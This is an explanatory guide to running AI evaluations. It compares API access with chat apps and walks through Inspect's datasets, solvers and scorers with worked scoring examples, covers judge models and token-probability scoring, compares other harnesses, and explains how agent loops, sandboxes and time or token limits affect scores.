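# Running AI evaluations with open tools such as Inspect, and testing models that have no API by hand

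## What is an AI evaluation, and who can run one?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, and it produces a score or a judgement. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The input may be a single exam question or a broken computer program with an instruction to repair it. A few lines of code, a second model or a person with an answer key can grade the output.

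A firm may test two models to decide which to buy, while a government may test a new model to find out whether it makes cyberattacks easier. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government AI institutes, advises evaluators to settle the purpose first, because the choice of test, the scoring and the reporting all depend on it. It also distinguishes the ability a tester cares about, such as answering graduate-level science questions, from the test used as a proxy for it. A high score is only evidence of the ability, and sometimes weak evidence.

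Testers usually reach a model through a programming interface (API) or a chat app, and the two do not give access to quite the same system.

### Model, API and chat app

A model is a trained neural network, a very large collection of numbers that are fixed when training stops. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, or token. A computer picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. On its own, the network has no web access and no memory of earlier conversations.

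An API (application programming interface) lets a tester's program send text to a model and get text back. The model runs on the servers of its developer or of another company, called the model host. A chat app, such as ChatGPT or the Claude website, is the product that the public uses. Its maker adds instructions, menus, tools and usage limits to the model.

Take an everyday question: how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?

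A tester who uses the API controls the whole request through a program. The program names a model and can include a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) or leave it out. It also lists the tools that the model may use. Without web search, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. The program can usually set the reasoning effort, which is roughly how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. The reply arrives as data, with token counts and other details that the program can store.

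Older guides would also list sampling parameters, the settings that control how much a model's answers vary. The best known is temperature. The software divides the network's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so at a low value the most likely token is chosen nearly every time, and at a high value less likely tokens are chosen more often. Some of the newest models no longer let testers set it, although the API still gives them more control than the app does. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p (a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens) and returns no log probabilities, which show how likely the network rated each token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5,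 and the reply leaves out the text of the model's reasoning unless the tester asks for a summary.

When a tester types the rice question into the Claude app, the model first receives a system prompt written by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt starts every conversation in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps. It provides current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises the prompt from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API. The company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so a tester cannot be certain that the published version is the one the model received with the rice question.

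In ChatGPT, it can be hard to tell which model answered. Users choose a model and a thinking level from a menu, and there is no temperature setting. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free accounts get GPT-5.6 Luna. On eligible paid accounts, the menu entry "GPT-6" runs GPT-6 Sol at the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. Accounts that have received a later update show an entry called "Latest", which runs GPT-6.2 at every level below Pro. ChatGPT may also switch to another model when a user reaches a thinking limit, so somebody asking sixty questions about food safety could start on one model and finish on another.

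An API request can specify a model more exactly if the tester uses a dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which refers to one frozen version. Other names are aliases, and the version behind them can change. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes chat-latest as a pointer to a model in current use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the version behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A test on 6 October and a repeat on 8 October would therefore have reached different models under the same name.

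The same name can also refer to different versions of a model. The technology site 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in the app may not be identical to the one in the API. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol through the API, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded the model's handling of images. It kept the model's name but advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

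A score from the API is thus unreliable evidence about what someone reads in ChatGPT on a phone, and vice versa. Whether to test the API or the app depends on the claim the tester wants to support. NAAIMES recommends test conditions as close as practical to those in which people will use the model, which means testing the app if the claim is about what the public gets from it. The API usually gives the tester more to work with when testing the most a network can do.

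### A few working terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 reported problems in Python software. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

An evaluation includes the benchmark, the choice of model, the settings, the number of attempts and the method of combining the scores. The terms vary, however. NAAIMES calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", but acknowledges that others often call the tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation".

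The network's guide mostly covers capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs a task. Propensity evaluations instead measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so.

An evaluation harness is software that sends test questions to a model, collects and scores the answers, and records the run, so testers don't have to paste in each question by hand. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds this process from parts that testers can swap.

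A SWE-bench item also needs a scaffold, because a model alone cannot open a file or run a program. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and instructions, then runs a loop in which the model requests an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. People usually call a model working inside a scaffold an agent. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is a scaffold, and, as Anthropic points out, an agent's score reflects the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic also calls a scaffold an "agent harness", so it is worth checking what "harness" means in a published result.

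An agent that writes code will also run it, so testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is often a container or a virtual machine. The isolation protects the rest of the system and makes the test easier to move to another laboratory. The transcript is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result.

### Who runs evaluations

Developers test their own models and products all the time, and much of this work is not meant for the public. Anthropic says it first improved Claude Code through quick changes based on feedback from staff and users. It added evaluations later, at first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The company distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests contain tasks that the agent struggles with, so their pass rate should start low.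 Regression tests check that the agent can still do what it did before, and it should pass them nearly every time. To interpret a developer's reported score of 98 per cent, a reader needs to know which kind of test produced it.

Several governments have set up institutes that test models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both countries belong to the network behind the NAAIMES guide. The network has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

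Non-profit groups and universities do a good share of the independent work. Epoch AI, a non-profit, runs benchmarks, gathers results from elsewhere and publishes them on a public site. Researchers at Princeton University study how reliably AI agents perform, and they shared their findings with NIST in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) while it was drafting guidance on automated testing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is for technical staff at AI developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that deploy AI systems.

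A reporter who plans a set of questions, types them into a chat app and grades the answers by a stated rule is running an AI evaluation. The reporter may be testing something closer to what readers use than what any laboratory tests.

A developer's own scores are often sound, but they do not remove the need for outside evaluation. Epoch AI found that the figures developers report for GPQA Diamond match independent runs. But the developer chooses the benchmark, the settings and the scaffold, and then decides which results to publish about a product it sells. Outsiders also mostly do not know what the developer put in the training data. This matters because, as NAAIMES warns, a model may score higher on a benchmark if its training included the contents, or even just the format, of the test. One remedy is to test models on data they have not seen. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that does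 this, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A reported score can leave out important details without anyone acting in bad faith. When OpenAI tested its older models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. Somebody who saw only the percentage would not have known that 23 problems were missing.

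Outside evaluators have interests and limits of their own. For a comparison of companies that host models, Epoch AI accepted free credits from OpenRouter, which sells access to many such hosts, for the experiments on its platform. Epoch AI disclosed the gift and said that it kept full editorial control. That is about the best way to handle such a gift, but the case shows how hard it is to test commercial systems independently. Outside evaluators are also short of money, and NAAIMES does not specify which of its recommendations a poorly funded evaluator should drop first. They can also test only the parts of a model that the developer lets them access.

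### Why shared tools appeared

For a long time, having more evaluators mostly led to more code rather than more checking of one another's work. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, written for the British institute in 2024, Allaire explained that organisations had kept their versions of the benchmarks to themselves, so they duplicated work, went without peer review and ran fewer evaluations than they wanted to. They also lacked shared standards of measurement. Two groups could publish scores for the same benchmark without either being able to see what the other had run.

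The UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the aim was to make it easier for many kinds of groups to develop evaluations and to collaborate. In the examples in UK AISI's *Inspect*, the same test file runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. To switch models, the tester installs the provider's software package, supplies an API key (a password for programs) and changes the model's name in the command.

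Later that year, the institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations it built with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection launched with dozens of benchmarks, including several agent benchmarks that had previously taken a lot of work to set up. By then, Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect itself, including some from AI developers and other government institutes.

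Another advantage of open code is that evaluators can keep a copy. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire its hosted Evals platform, so anyone with tests there had to plan a move.

Shared tools have not standardized how people run evaluations. Epoch AI compared four public code collections that run GPQA Diamond and found four different prompt wordings and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Two of the collections came from OpenAI, and even those differed from each other. In January 2026 NIST still judged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

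An evaluator starting out in late 2026 has three practical problems. The first is automating a test, so that software can put hundreds of items to a model and score the answers in a way that others can inspect. The second is testing without an API, either because a product has none or because the evaluator wants to test the app itself. ChatGPT's terms of use, as OpenAI summarises them, prohibit extracting data automatically or by program, so people have to type in the questions and copy out the replies by hand. The third is getting the same answer twice, since a model's output varies between runs and its maker may change it at any time.

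## How does a harness such as Inspect produce a score?

In Inspect, a task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions, the solver controls how the model works on each one, and the scorer grades the result. The tester chooses these parts and a model, and Inspect runs the evaluation.

### From a file of questions to a model call

A dataset is a list of samples. Each sample has an input, which is the text for the model, and usually a target, which is either the correct answer or a note on what a good answer should contain. According to UK AISI, a sample can also include answer choices, an identifier and files for a sandbox. Inspect can load datasets from CSV and JSON files or directly from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets.

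Benchmarks rarely arrive in this layout, so the tester often has to write a short conversion function. HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, stores each correct answer as a number starting from 0, whereas Inspect expects a capital letter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* converts 0 to A, 1 to B and so on. If the conversion were off by one letter, every right answer would be marked wrong, probably without an error message. Reading a few converted samples and running the task on 50 of them costs little and can catch such a mistake before the tester pays for the full run.

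The simplest solver, generate(), sends the input to the model once and keeps the reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* describes a design in which each solver receives the conversation so far and the model's latest output, changes them if needed, and passes them on. One solver can add a system prompt, and another can rewrite the question to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The self_critique() solver gets a model to criticise the first answer and then asks the tested model for a better one. Scores with and without this step come from different tests, even though the questions are identical. In an agent evaluation, the solver is a loop in which the model uses tools.

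Every solver reaches the model through a common interface, which translates requests into the provider's format. Inspect supports more than 20 providers, and open models running on the tester's machines. The interface cannot add a setting that a model lacks. According to Inspect's changelog, since October 2026 a requested reasoning effort has had no effect on some Amazon Nova models, and the run continues with a warning. A tester who misses the warning could report a "high effort" score for a model that never received the setting.

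A setting such as temperature can come from several places. The task's own code has the lowest priority. A settings file named .env overrides it, and an option on the command line overrides both. Inspect looks for the .env file in the current folder and then in the folders above, so somebody who copies a colleague's task into an old project folder may run it at a temperature that appears nowhere in the task.

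Inspect sends many requests at the same time, because a benchmark with thousands of items would otherwise take days. Providers limit how many requests a customer can make, so the tester can cap the number of simultaneous connections. If a request fails because of a network fault, Inspect can send it again. It can also cache replies, which means storing them and reusing them when the same requests come up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect AI* recommends caching to save time and money. But reusing a reply gives no information about how much the model's answers vary or whether the provider has changed the model since the reply was stored.

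### Four questions, asked twice

Here is an invented test of four general-knowledge questions. In the file questions.csv, the input column contains each question and its lettered options, and the target column contains the correct letter. The code uses functions from Inspect's documentation as of November 2026.

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import csv_dataset
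from inspect_ai.scorer import pattern
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, prompt_template

TEMPLATE = """
Answer the following multiple-choice question. The last line of
your reply should read "ANSWER: X", where X is A, B, C or D.

{prompt}
"""

@task
def general_knowledge():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("questions.csv"),
        solver=[prompt_template(TEMPLATE), generate()],
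        scorer=pattern(r"ANSWER: ([A-D])\b"),
        epochs=2,
    )
```

If the tester saves this as quiz.py, the command `inspect eval quiz.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna` runs it. The first solver puts each question into the template and the second sends it to the model. With two epochs, the model gets every question twice, in separate conversations, so the run produces eight replies. For the first question, the model receives this text:

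```text
Answer the following multiple-choice question. The last line of
your reply should read "ANSWER: X", where X is A, B, C or D.

Which city is the capital of Australia?
A) Sydney
B) Canberra
C) Melbourne
D) Perth
```

Suppose the model writes "Sydney is the largest city, but Parliament sits in Canberra" and then, on a new line, "ANSWER: B". The scorer ignores the sentence about Parliament and searches for the word ANSWER followed by a colon, a space and a single letter from A to D. The round brackets in the code mark the part to keep, which here is B. The target is also B, so the reply gets a mark of 1.

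These are the eight final lines and their marks:

| Question | Target | First epoch | Second epoch | Mean mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | B | `ANSWER: B` (1) | `ANSWER: B` (1) | 1.0 |
| Planet nearest the Sun | C | `ANSWER: C` (1) | `ANSWER: **C**` (0) | 0.5 |
| Chemical symbol for sodium | D | `ANSWER: D` (1) | `ANSWER: D` (1) | 1.0 |
| Number of sides of a heptagon | A | `ANSWER: C` (0) | `ANSWER: A` (1) | 0.5 |

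Inspect first reduces the two marks for each question to one, by default their mean. The accuracy is then the mean over the questions:

(1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75

Inspect also reports a standard error, a rough measure of how far the accuracy might move if the test used other questions of the same kind. The formula is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the marks and n is their number. Here s is about 0.29 and n is 4, because Inspect combines the epochs into one mark per question before counting. The standard error is therefore about 0.14, which is large, as expected with only four questions.

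The mean is only one way to combine repeated answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists alternatives, including max, which takes the best mark for each question. With max, the accuracy of this run would be 1.0, because the model got every question right at least once. The at_least_2 rule gives a mark only if at least two attempts succeeded, so the accuracy would be 0.5. The same eight replies can therefore score 50, 75 or 100 per cent depending on the rule, and a percentage is not very useful unless the rule is named.

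The model actually answered seven of the eight correctly. In the second epoch it named Mercury as the planet nearest the Sun, but it put the letter in bold, as chat models often do. The asterisks that produce bold type came between the space and the letter, so the pattern did not match and the reply scored 0. Inspect labels such a score "invalid_response_format", so a tester who checks the log can easily find these cases.

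The tester can easily repair the damage by changing the pattern to allow asterisks before the letter, then using the `inspect score` command to mark the saved replies again, without rerunning the model. The accuracy rises to 0.875. In a comparison of several models, the tester has to apply the new pattern to all of them, otherwise the repair favours whichever model the tester happened to check.

The original 0 was unfair if the tester wants to know what the model knows about planets, because the answer was correct, but it reveals a real fault if the tester is a company whose own software reads the last line of each reply. Extraction causes this kind of trouble even in multiple-choice tests, and *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examines the resulting inconsistencies in marking.

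For multiple-choice questions, most people would use Inspect's built-in solver and scorer. The multiple_choice() solver adds the letters and the instructions, and the choice() scorer marks the result. To guard against a model that favours, say, the first option, the tester can shuffle the options when loading the data, and Inspect updates the target to match. A fixed random seed keeps the order the same on every run.

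A real test of this type is barely longer than the sketch. *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, published by the GitHub user tadamcz, loads GPQA Diamond, asks the model to reason and to finish with an "ANSWER" line, and marks the letter with choice(). It repeats each question 16 times, so the benchmark's 198 questions produce 3,168 replies per model. The code shuffles the options without fixing a seed, so another run may present them in a different order. It also uses an argument named plan, which current code calls solver, so the method is still a useful guide but some of the syntax is out of date.

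When the run ends, Inspect writes a log with the settings, the messages, the scores and any errors. The `inspect view` command opens the log in a browser, and other functions turn it into tables for analysis. The viewer shows one headline number for each run, by default the first metric of the first score. If a task runs a sanity check before its main scorer, that number may come from the sanity check unless the tester chooses a different headline metric.

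### What happens to failed questions

All eight requests in the example succeeded. In long runs, some requests usually fail, and how the harness handles those failures can change the score even if the model's answers stay the same.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. The model answers one correctly and one incorrectly. On the third, the scoring code crashes, and on the fourth, a judge model (a second model that marks the answer) returns no readable mark. If the run continues, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the two scored samples. If the crash had instead happened while the model was still working, the tester could have set Inspect to score the unfinished work. If the scorer then marked that work incorrect, the accuracy would fall to one third.

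Inspect scores an unreadable answer from the tested model as 0 because the failure is evidence about that model. It excludes an answer from the calculation when the judge's mark is unreadable, because the fault is then in the measuring instrument. This reasoning is sound, but if the judge fails more often on long or unusual answers, the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample, and the accuracy covers only the answers the judge could mark.

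Repeated attempts can hide such a gap. Suppose a judge model had marked the quiz and had failed to mark the model's incorrect first attempt at the heptagon question. The mean for that question would be 1.0 instead of 0.5, because the only remaining mark is a 1. The run would still show four scored questions and no unscored ones. The missing mark would be visible only in the results for the individual epochs.

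Refusals can disappear in a similar way. Inspect has a separate label for missing answers, such as empty replies or refusals that the scorer recognises, but it scores them 0, the same as wrong answers. When a task has several epochs, the default averaging removes the label. A model that declines to answer half the chemistry questions can then get the same accuracy as one that gets half of them wrong. Confusing the two may be acceptable when choosing a study aid, but it is a serious error in a test of dangerous knowledge.

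Inspect stops the whole run at the first sample error by default. This is sensible while a tester is still writing the task, but frustrating late in a long run. Testers can set a tolerance for errors or let the run continue regardless. They can also have Inspect retry the whole sample. Unlike resending a failed request, this may make the model answer the question again, and its answer may differ. The number of samples that were scored belongs next to the accuracy in any report.

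Bugs in the harness can also change scores. Version 0.3.277 of Inspect, released on 6 October 2026, fixed a bug that made two scorers give full marks whenever the software's cleanup of the target left it empty. Version 0.3.278, released three days later, corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, which may change scores on a rerun, according to the changelog. Eleven versions came out between 6 and 31 October. A tester who compares this month's model with last month's should check that both were tested with the same version of the harness.

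### Choosing a scorer

The quiz needed only a letter. Other answers are harder to mark, and each method makes its own kind of mistake.

The cheapest way to score an output is to compare its text with a target. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, the strictest option is exact(), which requires the whole output to equal the target after minor tidying. If the target is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra, of course" fails. The includes() scorer accepts the target anywhere in the output, so it would also accept "It is certainly not Canberra". This hardly matters in a hacking exercise where the target is a secret string the model could not guess. For ordinary questions, includes() can reward a model for mentioning every possibility.

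The f1() scorer gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the target, recall is the share of the target's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the target is "Battle of Hastings" and the answer is "Hastings", precision is 1 and recall is one third, so F1 is 0.5. The answer "not the Battle of Hastings" would score higher, because the formula ignores how "not" changes the meaning.

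Pattern matching, as in the quiz, lets the model reason at length before it gives a short answer, but it can wrongly deny a mark or wrongly give one. The \b in the sketch above requires the letter to stand alone. Without it, the reply "ANSWER: Canberra" would match, and the scorer would extract the C of Canberra. Since C was Melbourne, the model would lose the mark despite naming the right city. If C had been the correct option, the reply would have earned the mark only because Canberra starts with C.

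The same mathematical answer can be written in different ways, such as 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x, so Inspect's math() scorer checks whether the model's answer and the target are mathematically equivalent. It never runs the model's answer as a program, so any harmful code in the answer is not executed.

The natural way to mark a program is to run it. A custom scorer in Inspect can examine the sandbox, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring*, so it can put the model's program there, run a set of tests and give a mark if they pass. This checks what the program does, regardless of how it is written, but the tests can miss errors. If the model has to write a function that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains the same number twice, a function that also deletes repeated numbers would pass. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a particular error message that isn't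 in the instructions.

All of these methods fail on some answers. One question in Inspect's documentation asks which settings make browser cookies secure, and its target is "secure samesite and httponly". A good answer might list the same settings in another order and explain each one. exact() would reject that answer, though a person would accept it at once. Inspect can instead give the question, the answer and the target to a judge model. By default, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the judge must finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and Inspect extracts the letter by matching a text pattern.

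A judge model can misread an answer or accept a confidently stated mistake. If the tester does not name a judge, the model under test marks its own answers. This is convenient for a first trial, but in a published comparison it means that each model has a different judge. The command-line option --model-role assigns the marking to another model. The tester should also keep the same judge throughout a comparison, because replacing it can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.

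Several judges can mark the same answer. Inspect then takes the most frequent mark, as the UK AI Security Institute documents, or it can keep every mark so that the tester can see where the judges disagree. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that summarises their agreement, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives about 0. High agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but they can still all be wrong if they share a misconception.

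It is usually best to use the most mechanical scorer the question permits, and to change the question if that allows mechanical scoring without spoiling the test. When only a judge model can score the answers, a person can score a random sample of the same answers and count how often the judge was wrong.

### Scoring by token probability

All the methods so far grade text that the model has written. Older harnesses often instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to each answer option as a continuation of the question. They count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

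An option may consist of several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward for a computer, so harnesses add their logarithms:

log P(option) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ... + log p(last token)

In an invented example with two options, the first is a single token with probability 0.20, whose logarithm is about −1.61. The second has four tokens, each with probability 0.60. Their product is about 0.13 and its logarithm about −2.04, so the first option wins. The second option loses only because it is longer, since each of its tokens is more probable than the first option's single token. Some harnesses therefore divide the sum of the logarithms by the option's length. The second option then averages about −0.51 per token and wins. The scoring rule thus determines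 which option counts as the model's answer, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

The method gives an answer for every question, and nothing has to be extracted from the model's text, so stray asterisks cannot make a correct answer count as wrong. The method also works on a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. If asked to finish with "ANSWER: B", a base model might write another quiz question instead.

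Comparing the probabilities of the answer options straight after the question is a less natural test for a modern chat model. Many current models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and this method skips it. The result shows which option the network gives the highest probability at that point, which may differ from what the model would tell a user.

Access is the more immediate obstacle. To rank the options, the harness needs the probability of text the tester supplied, but many closed APIs return only the text the model generated, as GPT-6 Astra's does, or add probabilities for a few likely tokens at each step of generation. With an open model, the tester can run the network and read every probability directly.

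Newer tools still support the method where the probabilities are available. NVIDIA offers it in its evaluation software for multiple-choice benchmarks and aims to match the results of lm-evaluation-harness, an older harness. Inspect has related scorers that measure how well a model predicts a given text. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. These scorers, too, work only if the model host returns probabilities for the prompt.

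### How Inspect compares with other harnesses

Much of a harness's design reflects when and why it was built. EleutherAI, a research group that formed around open models, built lm-evaluation-harness to run many academic benchmarks the same way on many language models. Ranking answer options by probability suits that work. Hugging Face later used the harness for its public leaderboard of open models. The harness remains a natural choice for comparing base models or checking successive versions of a network during training.

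Researchers at Stanford University released HELM in 2022 because most comparisons of models reported only accuracy, and different models had often been given different tests. HELM tested models on a common set of scenarios and added measures including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in wording, bias and toxic language. It suits somebody who wants a broad profile of a model, but a tester with a new question may find its structure a burden.

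OpenAI's simple-evals is much smaller. OpenAI published it in 2024 to show how it had obtained the accuracy figures released with its new models, and never meant it to be a general platform. The code is short enough to read in an afternoon, which is an advantage over the larger harnesses.

OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is designed for large comparisons across many datasets. It covers both Chinese and English well and can split a big job among many processors. Groq, which makes chips for running models, released openbench in 2025. Openbench runs on Inspect and adds a simple command line with ready-made benchmarks, so users can send the same test to different model hosts. Because it runs on Inspect, agreement between the two is not agreement between independent harnesses.

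The UK institute built Inspect for its own tests of the most capable models, in which a model may have to search a computer system or write and run code. Inspect can also run simple quizzes, and its solver can hold anything from one request to a complete agent. For a plain multiple-choice test of an open base model, lm-evaluation-harness may be quicker to set up. Inspect makes more sense if the tester expects to add tools, custom scoring or closed models later.

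### Who adopted Inspect, and who looks after it

*Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) describes Apollo Research's decision to give up a working harness for a shared one. The organisation, which tests models for scheming among other things, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own harness over the previous year. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would retire that harness and build all new evaluations in Inspect.

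Apollo gave several reasons against the move. Its own software did exactly what it needed, and a general tool would add unnecessary complexity. New features might arrive more slowly if somebody else had to approve them. Moving the old evaluations could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo also disagreed with part of Inspect's design. Its own harness emphasized type safety, which means catching certain mistakes, such as text where a number belongs, before the program runs. Inspect did not, and Apollo expected such differences to last.

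On the other hand, shared tools were meant to end duplicated work, such as building ways to run large tests and isolate the code that models write. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its evaluations for partners who used other software. If most evaluators settled on one harness, they could exchange tests and discuss methods without that conversion. This benefit depends on others adopting the same harness, and Apollo said openly that it hoped they would.

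The developers' support seems to have influenced Apollo's decision after the trial as much as the software did. Apollo ran into various problems with Inspect but judged none of them fundamental. The developers, led by JJ Allaire, often answered complicated questions within hours, and they added many features by the morning after Apollo asked for them. Few users can expect such service. Apollo also had good reason to present its decision well, though it described the drawbacks in more detail than such announcements usually do.

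The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* has since used Apollo as an example, with a slight change of emphasis. It reports that Apollo switched because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build, specifically secure sandboxes for agents and tools for looking inside models. Apollo's original announcement was about features it expected Inspect to gain in future. Apollo was relying on the developers to add them, and that decision looks better now than it could have then.

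METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running evaluations in the cloud. It also contributes code to Inspect itself, and one of its engineers called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. According to the institute, other government bodies use Inspect too, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. The institute supplied these figures and chose the testimonials. They show that serious evaluators rely on Inspect, but not what share of all evaluations run on it.

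Apollo expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years. Two years later, work continues at a brisk pace, and the UK AI Security Institute now develops Inspect together with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, that London non-profit now maintains Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, which has grown to more than 200 evaluations and accepts code only from contributors approved in advance. Someone who finds a wrong score may need to work out whether the fault is in the harness or the test, because the two reports go to different organisations.

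## What changes when the model under test is an agent?

In the quiz, each question took one request to the model. An agent may send hundreds of requests on a single task, and between them it edits files, runs programs and reads the results. The harness now has to provide a place for this work, determine when the agent must stop, and keep a record of what it did.

### The agent loop

In an invented example task, a booking program rejects 29 February and the agent has to fix it. The harness starts a fresh sandbox, copies the program into it, and sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "run the tests". The harness runs the tests in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model may then call tools to open a file, change a line and run the tests again. This continues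 until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, and then the scorer checks the program.

The model has no memory between requests, so each request has to contain the conversation so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first step and 100,000 on the hundredth. Over 100 steps it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a failed repair, the agent may well try it again.

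In Inspect, the whole arrangement fits into a task definition much like the one for the quiz (imports omitted):

```python
@task
def booking_repairs():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("bugs.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=60), text_editor()]),
        scorer=tests_pass(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=200,
        token_limit=5_000_000,
        time_limit=3600,
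    )
```

The solver react() is Inspect's ready-made agent loop. The two tools let the model run commands and edit files. Docker is widely used container software. The tester would have to write tests_pass(), a custom scorer that runs tests on the repaired program.

The choice of tools is part of the test, because a model can score lower than it should if something it needs is missing. For its early hacking exercises, AISI (2024) gave models a Python interpreter, a command shell and a way to edit files. It added specialist software for the harder exercises because human contestants would have it. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, by Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, describes an older case in which GPT-4o kept calling software packages that the test environment lacked. When Transluce added the packages, the share of tasks solved rose from 68.6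 to 78 per cent.

### When a run ends early

An agent can run for hours without making progress, at the tester's expense, so the tester sets limits. The sketch above stops a run after 200 messages, 5 million tokens or one hour, whichever comes first. Inspect can also limit working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded provider. Otherwise, those delays could use up the agent's time and make it look less capable.

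When a run reaches a limit, Inspect stops the agent, records the limit in the log and scores the work done so far. In a coding task, an unfinished repair may already pass the tests and get full marks without being submitted, but in a task to find a secret string, an agent that was one step away gets 0. A tester could instead exclude such runs or count them all as failures.

Limits can even reverse a ranking. On the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a rerun in which the gap widened to 11.4 points. The newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of its runs and the older one in 29 per cent, often during slow jobs such as large installations. The instructions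 didn't mention a time limit, so neither model could plan for it. On the tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model was 7 points ahead.

That last comparison doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex is the better model, because removing the tasks with time-outs probably removed many of the slow ones. The leaderboard's original measure may also matter to a customer who needs an answer within the hour. But the original gap probably wasn't due to a loss of programming skill.

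Token limits have a similar effect. AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with different token budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25 per cent when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. About 8 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only with more than ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scores levelled off within the standard budget. More tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

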